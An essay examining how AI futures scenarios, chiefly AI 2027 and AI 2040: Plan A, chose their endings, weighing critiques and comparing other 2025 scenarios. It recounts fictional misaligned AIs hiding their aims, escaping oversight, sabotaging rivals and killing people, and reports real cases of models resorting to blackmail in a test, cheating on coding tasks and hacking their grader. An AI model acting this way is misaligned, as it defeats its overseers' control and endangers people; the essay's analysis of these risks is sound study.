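When the AI 2027 team got to the stranger parts of 2027, they paused to run war games and took ideas from them. In one game, someone suggested using very capable AIs to build lie detectors that worked. This made a treaty between the United States and China much easier to trust, because each side could regularly ask the other's leaders whether they were cheating. It also let the president test his own officials' loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says nobody on the team had thought about any of this until it happened in the game. They considered publishing one of the games as the scenario, but decided to write their own story. In all, they ran about 25 such exercises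 and received comments from more than 100 people.

The team wrote the race ending first. In an 80,000 Hours video about the scenario, Kokotajlo explained that at each step they had asked what would most plausibly happen next. *AI 2027* says they "weren't trying to reach any particular ending".

They then went back to the committee's vote and wrote the slowdown ending, which took several drafts. This time they fixed the outcome in advance and asked what would be most likely to leave humans in control, given that Agent-4 was already misaligned and power was already concentrated in a few hands. FLI had set a similar task in its 2022 contest, but these authors set their own. Kokotajlo calls the result one and a half scenarios.

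The authors warn on the website that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. They prefer the vote to slow down, but they don't endorse many of the decisions that follow it. Lifland told AXRP that they included this ending to show what success might look like and where the two paths divided. They also worried that a single ending would make them seem surer of disaster than they were.

In AI 2027's slowdown ending, OpenBrain gains only a few months, and its researchers can't be sure that they have aligned their AI. It turns out to be aligned, but Lifland thinks all five authors would agree that the researchers were lucky. Before settling on this ending, the team tried for a while to write one that would still turn out well if alignment needed much longer. They couldn't find a version that seemed realistic, because it required assumptions about geopolitics that they did not believe.

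That abandoned ending may be better evidence of the authors' pessimism than the published one in which everybody dies. They wanted a robust happy ending, had a reason to write one, and failed. But they were starting from a very bad position. By October 2027 in the story, a hostile AI runs much of the leading company's daily work and China is two months behind. An author who lets governments act sooner has more options, and the team took up that problem in its 2026 scenario.

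The claim that they weren't aiming for a particular ending also needs qualification. Asked how they had decided that the AI would be misaligned, Lifland said this was probably just the team's median view at the start, and that it is hard to change a view like that. They had numerical forecasts for computing power and the speed of AI progress, but nothing comparable for alignment. Instead, they worked out on a whiteboard what the AI would want at each stage of the story. So the authors may well have written the story without choosing its ending in advance, but they started with a belief that made the race ending likely.

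The war games could provide a rough check. If other players, starting from a similar position, also lost control of the AI in most of the 25 or so games, the ending would depend less on the authors' own expectations. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, MIRI researcher Max Harms asked Kokotajlo to compile those results. However, the players were not a random sample, because the team had found them and they were willing to spend hours role-playing an AI crisis.

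### The most likely option, and when the authors departed from it

Lifland says that the team tried to choose the most likely answers to the large questions of when AGI would arrive, whether the AI would be misaligned, and how far the government would get involved. The details had to be specific even when no specific answer was likely. For Agent-4's goals, for example, they chose the idea that an AI comes to value things such as knowledge, resources and influence for their own sake because these have helped it complete many different tasks. This was their leading guess, although Lifland recalls that they gave it a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

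They also made an exception for surprises. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. The most likely course for any given month is that nothing does, so an author who follows the rule month by month will never include a surprise. But over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.97³³ ≈ 63%.

The uneventful story is therefore less likely than not, even though the author chose the likelier option every month. The 3% figure is Lifland's example. The team tried to avoid this problem by including some strange events, and he thinks they probably should have included more, although critics could have pointed to each one as improbable.

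The team kept some other choices because they would have been difficult to change. When they started in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be clearly ahead, so they gave OpenBrain a lead of several months over its American rivals. By the time they published, several companies were close together. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely, but changing the lead would have affected almost every part of the plot. *AI 2027* therefore reflects a few of its authors' beliefs from 2024 rather than April 2025.

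### From takeover to extinction

The rule explains why the AI takes over in the race ending. It does not explain why everyone dies.

Lifland told AXRP that he puts the chance that a misaligned AI in control would kill all humans at less than 50%, and that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. He thinks such an AI would need very few of its resources to keep people alive, perhaps by moving them to Antarctica while it used the rest of the planet, so even an AI that cared about humans only very slightly might do it. But people would get in the way of its building work and might pose a small risk to it.

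Suppose an author puts the chance of an AI takeover at 70%, which is Kokotajlo's reported figure for catastrophe borrowed as an illustration, and the chance of extinction after a takeover at 50%. The chance of extinction is then

0.70 × 0.50 = 35%.

The same author gives a 35% chance to a takeover that people survive and 30% to no takeover. If the chance of extinction after a takeover falls slightly, to 45%, the three outcomes look like this:

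| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| AI takes over and people survive | 38.5% |
| AI takes over and kills everyone | 31.5% |
| AI does not take over | 30% |

If Lifland had written only the outcome he considered most likely of these, his last scene would have been a takeover with survivors, not the one he published. Under the same rule, a co-author whose estimate was exactly 50% could have written either of the two.

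The race ending would count as doom even if people survived the takeover, under any definition of doom that includes disempowerment. But readers who took its extinction scene as the authors' forecast would conclude that they thought a hostile AI would probably kill everyone, when they put the chance at about 50%.

Lifland did not say why the team chose an ending in which people die when they considered survival about equally likely. Concreteness may have played a part, since the authors wanted to avoid ending the story with a general claim that the AI wins somehow. A biological attack also gives the story a final scene, which disempowerment would not. The ending still leaves some possibility of survival, because robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies, which the AI might one day revive.

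The authors think humanity has already lost by the end of 2027, more than two years before the attack. In the meantime, the AI waits until its robots and factories can run without people. Lifland says the authors have no strong view about how long that would take. If they had ended the story in 2029, readers would have seen cures for cancer and ageing and a treaty between the two great powers. Nobody would have died, and the same AI would have been in charge.

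### The year in the title

In November 2025, the authors added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI when they published the scenario, but that their medians were somewhat later. By Lifland's figures, Kokotajlo's median was one year later than the scenario's date, and his own was four years later. Alexander said at the time of publication that there was only about a 20% chance of things going as fast as the scenario shows.

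These comparisons may understate the difference. In the story, superintelligence arrives after AGI, in December 2027. Lifland thinks Kokotajlo's median for superintelligence may have been around 2030 when they began writing.

When work on AI 2027 began in 2024, lead author Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. His median had moved later by the time of publication, but shifting the events to 2028 or 2029 would have required a great deal of rewriting. The team kept the original dates because 2027 was still close to the year the other authors considered most likely.

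Writing a story in stages can also make it faster than its author expects. In a later version of his forecast, Lifland's median year for AI that can fully automate coding was 2032, and his median time from there to AGI was about a year and a quarter. A story that gave each stage its median length would reach AGI in 2033, two years before Lifland's median for AGI, which was 2035. The gap arises because each stage could take much longer than its median, and these possible delays add up.

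Harms made much the same point in his review for MIRI by comparing the scenario to a building project. People who plan one step at a time imagine each step going normally, and they finish late because something always goes wrong. A war over Taiwan or a sudden new law might delay AI development in the same way. He therefore predicted that people would look back on *AI 2027* as too fast, and he wished its authors had warned readers more prominently.

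The authors had put part of the warning in a footnote. Lifland later said the title was one reason so many readers focused on the exact year, and that some were annoyed to find that 2027 wasn't the authors' median estimate.

### Harms, Buterin and Marcus on the same endings

Readers who disagreed with the authors about the risk or the dates also disagreed about which ending was believable, though their views on the endings did not always match their own estimates.

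Harms's best guess is that all humans will be dead, or effectively dead, within about six years of the scenario's publication, and his most likely year for losing control of AI is 2028. He considers the race ending the only realistic one and says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". He expects that Agent-4 would have foreseen the committee's vote and escaped from its data centre beforehand. He also doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment seriously enough. If one country rolled back its models, he thinks, the other would overtake it, and if both stopped, someone elsewhere would continue.

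Although Harms accepts the ending, he doesn't believe in the biological attack, which he considers unnecessary. He expects a superintelligence to replace people with more efficient tools and to turn those who remain into something like pets, or to tell them to kill themselves.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also objects to the weapon, but for a different reason: he thinks it could easily fail. He expects superhuman AI later than 2027, but in *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) he mostly leaves the dates aside. He complains that the leading AI gains almost unlimited power while everyone else's defences stay much as they are today. In the race ending, the world has cured cancer and ageing by 2029, and Buterin argues that a civilisation capable of this could also protect itself from a virus.

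He gives a rough example. Better air filtering and ultraviolet light might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4. Tests that quickly tell people they have caught it, so that they isolate themselves, might cut it by another factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by 1.5. Together these make

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

A person with measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, infects about 15 others in a population with no immunity. If that number is divided by 18, each case leads to less than one new case, so the outbreak dies out. The numbers are only guesses, and the factor of 3 assumes that the tests can detect a germ designed to spread unnoticed. But Buterin's argument doesn't require a perfect defence, because an AI that already held a strong position might decide not to risk an attack that had a good chance of failing even partly.

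The argument depends, as Buterin says, on someone being free to organise the defence. Some local authorities must be outside the leading AI's control, and the AI must not be able to hack everyone's defences at once or control what people read and believe. In the race ending, none of these conditions holds by 2030. The American and Chinese AIs have merged, the leaders of both countries follow the AIs' advice, and most people trust them. Lifland would say that humans had already lost by then, whatever weapon the AI used.

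Buterin's main disagreement with the authors is about whether a single AI would get that far ahead. Lifland has moved some way towards Buterin's view and now expects several companies to stay close together. He is less sure that this would protect anyone, because misaligned AIs from different companies might cooperate.

Buterin doesn't trust the slowdown ending either, and for the same reason. Humanity survives in it only as long as one superintelligent system remains well behaved, and he can't see how people would ever escape from that position. He distrusts this happy ending even though his timelines are slower than AI 2027's and he has more faith in defence.

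In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry's promises, calls the race ending a work of fiction with the appearance of science. He highly doubts that AGI will arrive within three years, though he can't rule it out within ten, and thinks that AI might never escape human control. He says his comments apply only to this ending, the darker of the two.

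To show how unlikely that ending is, Marcus supposes that it depends on eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance. The chance of all eight is 0.05⁸, or about 1 in 26 billion, which he calls "indistinguishable from zero".

This calculation is much weaker than it looks. The tiny result comes almost entirely from assuming that the eight developments are independent. Lifland argues that they are closely related. If AI learned to automate coding quickly, for example, this would be a sign that the remaining steps to superintelligence were also easier than people had thought. Suppose that the first development has a 5% chance but makes each of the other seven 90% likely, given the ones before it. The total is then

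0.05 × 0.90⁷ ≈ 2.4%.

That would still make the race ending unlikely, but hundreds of millions of times more likely than Marcus calculates. He also calculates the chance of only one route to disaster. If there are many routes, their chances add up, so disaster need not be improbable even if each route is. Kokotajlo himself says the chance of exactly this scenario is extremely small.

Marcus's argument about timing is stronger. He points to driverless cars and to earlier promises about fixing chatbots' mistakes, and argues that if one early step is late, everything after it is late too. Harms makes the same argument, but Marcus expects much longer delays. Delays would only postpone the ending, though, and at least one of his doubts now looks too strong. In 2025 he thought it unlikely that AI agents would be reliable enough to speed up AI research within months. When Lifland spoke to AXRP in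 2026, the evaluation group METR was reporting that the best models succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about 14 hours, up from perhaps 2 hours a year earlier. Succeeding half the time isn't the same as being reliable, but 5% seems a low estimate for that step.

The three readers' views of the race ending roughly match their expectations about AI. Harms, who expects catastrophe soon, believes it, while Marcus, who expects AGI much later, doesn't. Buterin falls between them because he accepts the danger but disputes the last step. Their views of the slowdown ending don't follow this pattern, since Harms and Buterin both distrust it and Marcus doesn't discuss it.

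### Do the authors' credentials make the future look settled?

Saffron Huang, who works on the effects of AI on society, worried more about the forecast's effect on readers than about its accuracy. Soon after *AI 2027* came out, she wrote on social media that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately was "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She argued that the authors heavily emphasized their forecasting records, which would lead people who had rarely thought about AI to see one future as practically inevitable.

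Huang developed the objection in *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a Reboot podcast conversation with Jessica Dai. She found it hard to tell which of the story's claims rested on the research. She also disliked that the authors described one precise path into the future and only then said it could be wrong by a wide margin, when readers already had that path in mind. The second ending did not reassure her. She thought the scenario left most people with nothing to do, since only a couple of committee votes separated extinction from a journey to the stars. A friend of hers who works in AI safety had found the scenario depressing.

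Kokotajlo replied to her directly, and Huang summarises his answer. He didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, but he doubted the scenario would have that much influence. The team planned to publish a positive vision and policy recommendations later, and he thought people would understand these better once they had seen where the world was heading by default. He also preferred broad public discussion to leaving the matter to a few powerful people, since he didn't assume that anyone in charge had it under control.

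Kokotajlo took the danger of a self-fulfilling prophecy more seriously in his interview with Jasmine Sun, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. He said AI companies might use *AI 2027* to raise money, or to justify cutting corners by saying that China would do the same, and that this sometimes kept him up at night. Marcus thinks it has already happened, and calls such stories practically marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic. In his defence, Kokotajlo argues that the companies would find another excuse without this one, and that people can't avoid a danger that nobody will describe to them.

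His answers address Huang's worry about influence better than they address her point about credentials. The authors' records are real, but Lifland's place on the leaderboard and the success of *What 2026 looks like* both come from questions that have already been answered. The credentials therefore support the story's first two years much more than either ending.

AI 2027 states in a box on its website that its forecast is substantially better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after that. In another box, where the story splits into two endings, it compares the forecasting task to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. But the story continues month by month in the same assured tone, and a reader who skips the boxes won't notice where the forecast becomes less well grounded.

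Huang thought Kokotajlo underrated his influence, and asked why the team hadn't waited to publish the forecast and recommendations together. The recommendations didn't come out until 2026.

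## 2025: what other authors wrote, and whether their endings match their estimates

Several other authors wrote about the future of AI in the same year as the AI 2027 team and had roughly the same public evidence. Their endings range from everyone dying to AI being one more useful tool. Six of these works make a good comparison, but only one comes with its authors' numerical estimates of the risk.

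Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation that became MIRI, and Nate Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025, and one of its three parts is a story about an AI called Sable. In February 2025, Joshua Clymer published a shorter story, "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years". In the podcast interview *Where Human Civilization Might Crumble First*, Faggella introduces him as a safety researcher at Redwood Research who used to work at METR. Rudolf Laine, who had studied how much language models know about themselves, also published *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* in February.

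Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group at Charles University in Prague, wrote the paper "Gradual Disempowerment" with five co-authors. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote the essay "AI as Normal Technology". The last of the six, *The future of AI*, is by four researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. It tells five stories with two endings each.

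| Authors | Probability of catastrophe | Timeline | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 99.5% (Yudkowsky), above 95% (Soares) | No date | Everyone dies |
| Clymer | No overall figure found | Two years in the story, though he expected slower progress | AI kills most people and keeps the rest in enclosures |
| Laine | No overall figure found | AI can do nearly all cognitive work by about 2030 | People are alive in 2040, but most have little influence |
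| Kulveit and co-authors | None in the paper | No date | Humanity permanently loses its influence |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | They reject such estimates as a guide to policy | Decades | People stay in control and life changes gradually |
| Centre for Future Generations | The team considered likelihoods and left them out | Different in each scenario | Ten endings, from cheap everyday AI to rule by machines |

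### Certain of the ending, unsure of the path

The two figures for Yudkowsky and Soares come from *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, Konstantinou's review of their book. The figures are hard to compare with other people's because the review doesn't make clear whether they account for the chance of the worldwide ban on advanced AI research that both men want. The book's claim that everyone will die is conditional on someone building superintelligence. Someone 99.5% confident in that claim who saw a 20% chance of a lasting ban would put the overall chance of extinction at 0.8 × 99.5%, or about 80%. Either way, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the ending they consider most likely, which is extinction.

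In the story, Sable quietly gathers money and power and sabotages rival AI companies. With human help, it then engineers a virus that causes cancer, which makes people depend on it even more. Everyone dies once Sable no longer needs them.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that "the only part of the story that is a prediction is its final ending", and only if the world lets such a story begin. By contrast, *AI 2027*, which aimed for predictive accuracy, expressed the most confidence in its account of the first two years and the least in its endings.

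Yudkowsky and Soares can be surer of the ending than of any path to it for the same reason that Marcus's tiny probability was misleading: there may be many paths. Suppose a hostile superintelligence has 20 independent ways to destroy humanity, each with a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 98.8%.

An author could doubt each of the 20 stories and still be nearly certain of the ending they share. But all 20 assume that the AI is hostile, or at least indifferent, and that it is far more capable than the people trying to stop it. If there is a 30% chance that at least one of those assumptions is wrong, the total falls to about 69%, and adding more stories cannot raise it above 70%. Nearly all of the disagreement about the book is therefore about these assumptions, which the Sable story takes for granted.

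Konstantinou, who teaches English and writes novels, finds the story thin, but agrees that its details don't matter to the argument. He objects to an earlier step, Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power, since power helps with almost everything. Konstantinou replies that wanting to cross the street doesn't make him want to conquer the city, even if conquering it would make crossing slightly easier. He thinks an AI might likewise seek some power and then stop. He fears instead that alignment will work, and that very powerful AI will faithfully serve a few company heads, investors and generals.

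### Clymer's worst case

Clymer's story ends almost as badly as the Sable story, but he told readers at the start that it was not a prediction. He didn't expect AI to advance as quickly or be as hard to control as it is in the story. He wrote down his worst nightmare, which he considered disturbingly plausible, because part of a safety researcher's job is to look for what could go wrong.

In the story, an AI company trains a model that develops its own goals and escapes the company's control. The AI helps start a war between the United States and China, then releases biological weapons. It keeps the survivors alive in enclosed habitats.

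Clymer's scenario is a warning about one danger, and its ending fits almost any non-negligible estimate of the risk. A count of endings would group Clymer with Yudkowsky and Soares, although he thought the future he described was unlikely and they thought theirs was almost inevitable. Its title, like that of *AI 2027*, makes the author's timeline easy to misread.

### How people could lose power without a takeover

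Kulveit and his co-authors wanted to show that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI plotting to seize it. They start by arguing that institutions serve people in large part because they need them, though voting and consumer choice matter too. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, so they have to keep those citizens reasonably content. Companies need workers and customers. Songs, news and ideas spread only if people make them and pass them on.

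If AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute in each of these roles, that source of influence disappears. A government that gets its revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen to voters, much as some oil-rich states can ignore theirs. The changes also reinforce each other, because automated companies can use their wealth to shape laws and culture in ways that favour more automation. Nobody has to intend the result, and each step may look sensible to whoever takes it. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that people could permanently lose the ability to change course, which they count as an existential catastrophe.

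The paper doesn't give a dated series of events, so it is closer to an argument than to a scenario, which also explains its ending. The authors were describing a route to disaster that they thought safety researchers had neglected, and a version in which institutions adapted in time would not have shown the danger. Readers can learn very little from the paper about how likely its six authors thought the disaster was.

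Laine's work has much more plot. He set out to describe how the future might go if current trends continued, and he made it "deliberately extremely specific", according to *A History of the Future*, a podcast version of the text. In his story, AI systems follow instructions well enough that none seizes the world. Because they succeed, machines do most of the work by 2040, and people who already owned capital or held office keep their advantages, while everyone else has little to bargain with.

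He had made the same argument in an essay a few weeks earlier. Once AI can replace labour, he wrote, money will matter more, and ambitious people who start with nothing will have few ways to rise. The scenario presents this argument as a history. One commenter agreed that AI would be able to do basically all cognitive work by around 2030, and concluded that governments should soon start planning together for what happens to most people.

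Laine may well have thought his ending likely, since he was extending trends instead of imagining the worst. But we can't tell from the story how likely he thought extinction was. He could have put it at 30% and still written about survival as the likelier outcome. Like Rapple's world in FLI's contest, his ending would count as doom under some definitions.

### How a think tank chose ten endings

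The Centre for Future Generations avoided choosing a single ending, using much the same method as the British government's scenarios for 2030. Its researchers listed 25 factors that could affect decisions about AI, then cut the list to nine. The nine include whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast and whether at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, sign a binding safety agreement. The researchers treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. They discarded any that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. Twenty outside experts commented on the drafts.

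| Scenario | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress stalls, and AI becomes a cheap everyday tool | Criminals use freely available models in a wave of cyberattacks |
| Big AI | Digital workers bring growth, but human workers lose out | A few companies become too powerful for governments to challenge |
| Diplomacy | After a major incident, AI develops steadily under strict control | Development slows, but competition starts it again |
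| Arms race | The United States and China go to war over Taiwan | A nuclear standoff leads to three rival blocs |
| Take-off | AI runs a rich world and mostly looks after people | Misaligned AIs take over and confine people to reserves |

The researchers considered giving the scenarios likelihoods but, like the British officials, decided against it. They wanted policymakers to think about what could lead to each future rather than which was most probable. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), who present the same stories in the paper *Advanced AI*, also say they are not predicting a single outcome.

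The team still had to judge likelihood, because discarding implausible combinations requires a view on what is plausible. For example, it ruled out an arms race in which AI had not yet automated AI research, because it thought governments would not care enough about AI to race. A general conclusion published with the scenarios is that futures without disruption "are unlikely", with no numerical probability given.

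The test of relevance also led the team to leave out futures in which very powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. Futures with misuse give policymakers more to prepare for, though the team did not think the futures it left out were improbable. A reader who treats the ten endings as a fair sample will therefore expect too much trouble from such models, even though the researchers never exaggerated the danger.

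The Centre for Future Generations' press release *'Business-as-usual' AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis* points out that AI brings significant change in every scenario the team examined. But the team chose the scenarios, so agreement among them cannot show that other futures are impossible. The researchers' better argument, which doesn't depend on the scenarios, is that existing AI systems could change work and culture a great deal once enough people use them.

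Outside comments led the researchers to add at least one ending. They first assumed that an arms race between the United States and China would lead to open conflict. Some reviewers thought both countries might act more cautiously and settle into a long standoff, so the team wrote that ending too. An author working alone might have kept the first assumption without noticing it.

The darkest of the ten endings closely resembles the race ending of *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the advisers. In both, misaligned AIs with different goals negotiate and build a joint successor. In the think tank's version, some of those AIs still have some sympathy for people, so the successor sets aside reserves that together cover an area about the size of North America. People live there comfortably but without purpose, and by 2196 only 220 million are left. Lifland thought a misaligned AI was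 about as likely to spare people as to kill them, so on his view neither story's outcome is much more likely than the other's.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, and to take decades to have its full effect. They argue that inventing new methods, developing useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them each have their own speed limit. Factories, for instance, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around them. In the future Narayanan and Kapoor describe, people remain in control, and many have jobs directing and supervising AI.

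They give no number, but their ending clearly follows from what they believe. They present "normal technology" as a description of AI today, a prediction and a recommendation, so they think this future is both likely and desirable. Their scenario has no final scene because they don't expect a sudden break in history.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is about how quickly the world changes in response to AI, so rapid progress in the models does not refute it. Progress inside AI companies is a harder test, because a company that builds AI faces few of the usual obstacles to adopting it. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with several of the AI 2027 authors in the magazine *Asterisk*. Both groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until something like strong AGI existed, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived in the near future. Their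 endings therefore differ at least partly because they expect strong AGI at different times.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject probabilities of catastrophe as a guide to policy because they see no sound way to calculate them. There are no earlier cases of machines wiping out a species like ours, so nobody can estimate the risk the way an insurer estimates the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes. Nor does anyone have a theory of advanced AI exact enough to calculate the odds, as a poker player can from the rules and the number of cards in the pack. That leaves personal judgement, and people's judgements differ by factors of a hundred or more.

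An invented example shows what this does to a policy decision. Suppose a ban on advanced AI would delay new medicines and so cost 100 million lives, but would certainly prevent an extinction that would otherwise kill 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the ban is worthwhile if the chance of extinction is above

100 million / 8 billion = 1.25%.

The result of this calculation depends on whose estimate of the risk the government uses, so it is less rigorous than it looks. A government would impose the ban if it relied on Soares's estimate, but not if it relied on an estimate of 0.5%. It would also have to guess how much harm the ban would do, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that attempts to restrict AI to a few trusted companies could even make catastrophe more likely. They also argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs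 that reasonable people can reject.

Konstantinou gives a reason to take this seriously. Yudkowsky has argued that countries should enforce a ban by destroying illegal data centres if necessary, even at the risk of war with a nuclear power. That position follows fairly naturally from an estimated 99.5% chance of extinction, but would seem reckless to someone with a much lower estimate.

The usual reply is that a decision still depends on a probability even if no one states it. A government that rejects the ban in the example is acting as if the risk were below 1.25%. Similarly, an author who offers a story as a forecast implies that it is more likely than the alternatives, and even one who offers it as a warning implies that the danger is likely enough to deserve attention. Scott Alexander made a similar case for stating such numbers in a 2024 blog post. He argued that people need some way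 to say how likely they think something is, and that a percentage is clearer than "a slight chance".

Other people can't necessarily infer someone's view of what is likely from the policy they choose, though the reply is right that nobody can choose a policy without such a view. If the ban in the example had only a 10% chance of working, it would be worthwhile only if the risk of extinction were above 12.5%, so a government that put the risk at 10% could reject it. It might also reject the ban because it valued freedom highly. Inferring a probability from a story is even harder, as Clymer's example shows.

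Narayanan and Kapoor's solution is to prefer policies that would help across a wide range of probabilities, such as better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. People can support these whether they put the risk of extinction at 1% or 20%. But Yudkowsky and Soares would say that such defences are useless against a superintelligence, so a government still has to decide how seriously to take their scenario.

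### Whether the Sable story is evidence

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the most direct attack on the use of fiction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They have an interest in the outcome because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and they say critics often tell them their work will destroy the world. They complain that nearly every chapter of the book is a story or opens with one. The chapter with the main argument for misalignment contains about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented AI called Mink, but almost no research on real AI systems.

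Barnett and colleagues want a theory about how training shapes an AI's motives to make predictions about today's AI, and they don't ask for proof from a superintelligence that does not exist yet. Millions of people use AI systems every day, often in situations unlike anything in the systems' training, and almost never catch them planning to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of what it wants, since its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this answer to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is plotting to poison the office. Such a plot is possible, but they think nobody should believe in one without specific evidence.

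Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence in an online appendix, where they list six kinds of bad behaviour. Their examples include an Anthropic model that resorted to blackmail in a test, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and chatbots that drove users into delusions. They say their theory predicts this behaviour, because they expect training to produce strange drives that only partly overlap with being helpful. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and flattery are typical human behaviours, so the list suggests that AI systems have picked up human drives from human writing.

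That reply may be correct, but it is less comforting than it sounds. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a superintelligent human would also be dangerous, because they would probably have selfish aims that other people don't share.

The charge that the theory is unfalsifiable goes a little too far, though Yudkowsky and Soares can't escape it completely. If bad behaviour is evidence for their theory, then good behaviour has to be evidence against it, a rule that Yudkowsky himself explained in a well-known essay years earlier. Suppose someone gives the theory a 50% chance, and expects to see serious misbehaviour in current AI with 90% probability if the theory is true and 60% if it is false. Seeing it should raise the estimate to

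(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%,

and not seeing it should lower the estimate to 20%. With these made-up numbers, the six cases support the theory slightly and come nowhere near justifying 99.5%. The theory would be truly unfalsifiable only if its supporters gave the same answer whatever they saw.

It is still hard to find an observation that would settle the dispute. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets and tried to hack the system that was grading them, and both sides could say they had expected something of the sort. Yudkowsky and Soares could point to a drive that nobody had intended, while Barnett and colleagues had already named reward hacking, in which an AI cheats to get a good score, as one of the most plausible future risks.

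Some of the essay's readers objected to the demand for experiments. One argued that certain dangers can't appear until AI is very capable, so their absence today is not reassuring. If a person can already think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a much cleverer AI could presumably think of it too. This is a fair defence of theoretical arguments in general, but it depends on the theory being good, and Barnett and colleagues think the theory is weak.

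Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on a comparison with evolution, which "trained" humans to have children but produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution could only adjust genes, which contain none of what a person learns in life. They think AI training is more like a child's upbringing, because it adjusts every connection in the network directly. For example, someone who grows up in a society where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

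The deepest disagreement is about whether engineers will get more than one chance. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a time before AI is strong enough to kill everyone and a time after. In their view, engineers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but could not take over the world. They expect AI to spend a long time at similar levels of power, while people find its faults and correct them, as OpenAI did with each successive GPT model.

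Correcting faults in this way works only if people can see them. In Clymer's story and the race ending of *AI 2027*, as in Bostrom's takeover story from 2014, the AI hides its aims while it is weak, so years of fixing obvious problems might leave the most dangerous one in place. Sable does much the same, but its success isn't evidence that a real AI would manage it, because Yudkowsky and Soares decided both what Sable would do and what the humans would notice. At most, the story shows that they can imagine a route to extinction without an obvious gap. That is a useful answer to someone who can't see how software could kill anybody, but it doesn't support the claim that nearly every route ends in extinction.

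## 2026: the AI 2027 team writes a good ending, and new kinds of author appear

On 9 July 2026, most of the AI 2027 team published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which ends well. Four of its six authors, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, had written *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander. The new authors were Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research. Alexander again rewrote parts of the text, but the team left him off the author list because, as he explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he did less this time and wanted more freedom to discuss the result.

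These two scenarios come fairly close to a controlled experiment on scenario authors. Much the same people, with much the same fears, wrote a scenario in which an AI race ends in extinction and then, fifteen months later, one in which people become very rich and nobody loses control of AI. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project post announcing the new scenario, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". Kokotajlo had told Saffron Huang in 2025 that a positive vision would follow the forecast.

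The comparison isn't perfect. Two of the authors changed, and Larsen took over from Kokotajlo as lead author, with the final say on content.

### The plot of Plan A

At first the story resembles *AI 2027*, with companies on course to build superintelligence in 2030. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the president proposes a deal to China, which accepts. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for business readers, both countries then declare their AI chips, pause the training of new models and let in each other's inspectors, until each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its computing power.

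Research restarts in 2030 under four principles. Companies go slowly enough to be confident that each step is safe. They publish almost all their research, although customers' conversations with AI stay private. Publishing helps companies in other countries catch up, which spreads power. Governments must also be able to undo what has happened if the deal collapses.

The last principle deals with a danger that the deal creates. Countries keep building data centres while it lasts, so if the race resumed, it would be faster than before. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that ten times as much computing power might make AI research about three times faster. At that rate, a hundred times as much would make it nine or ten times faster, and a year of research would take little more than a month. The authors therefore give both governments switches that can destroy the new data centres. As a cruder safeguard,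 China builds its data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the other country could easily seize them. The owner would destroy the chips rather than let that happen.

By 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and governments hold it there while huge numbers of AI researchers work on alignment inside guarded data centres. The American economy grows by about 50% in 2032. Most people lose their jobs, but the government charges companies for permits to run computers and robots, and pays out most of the money. Each American adult gets $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035.

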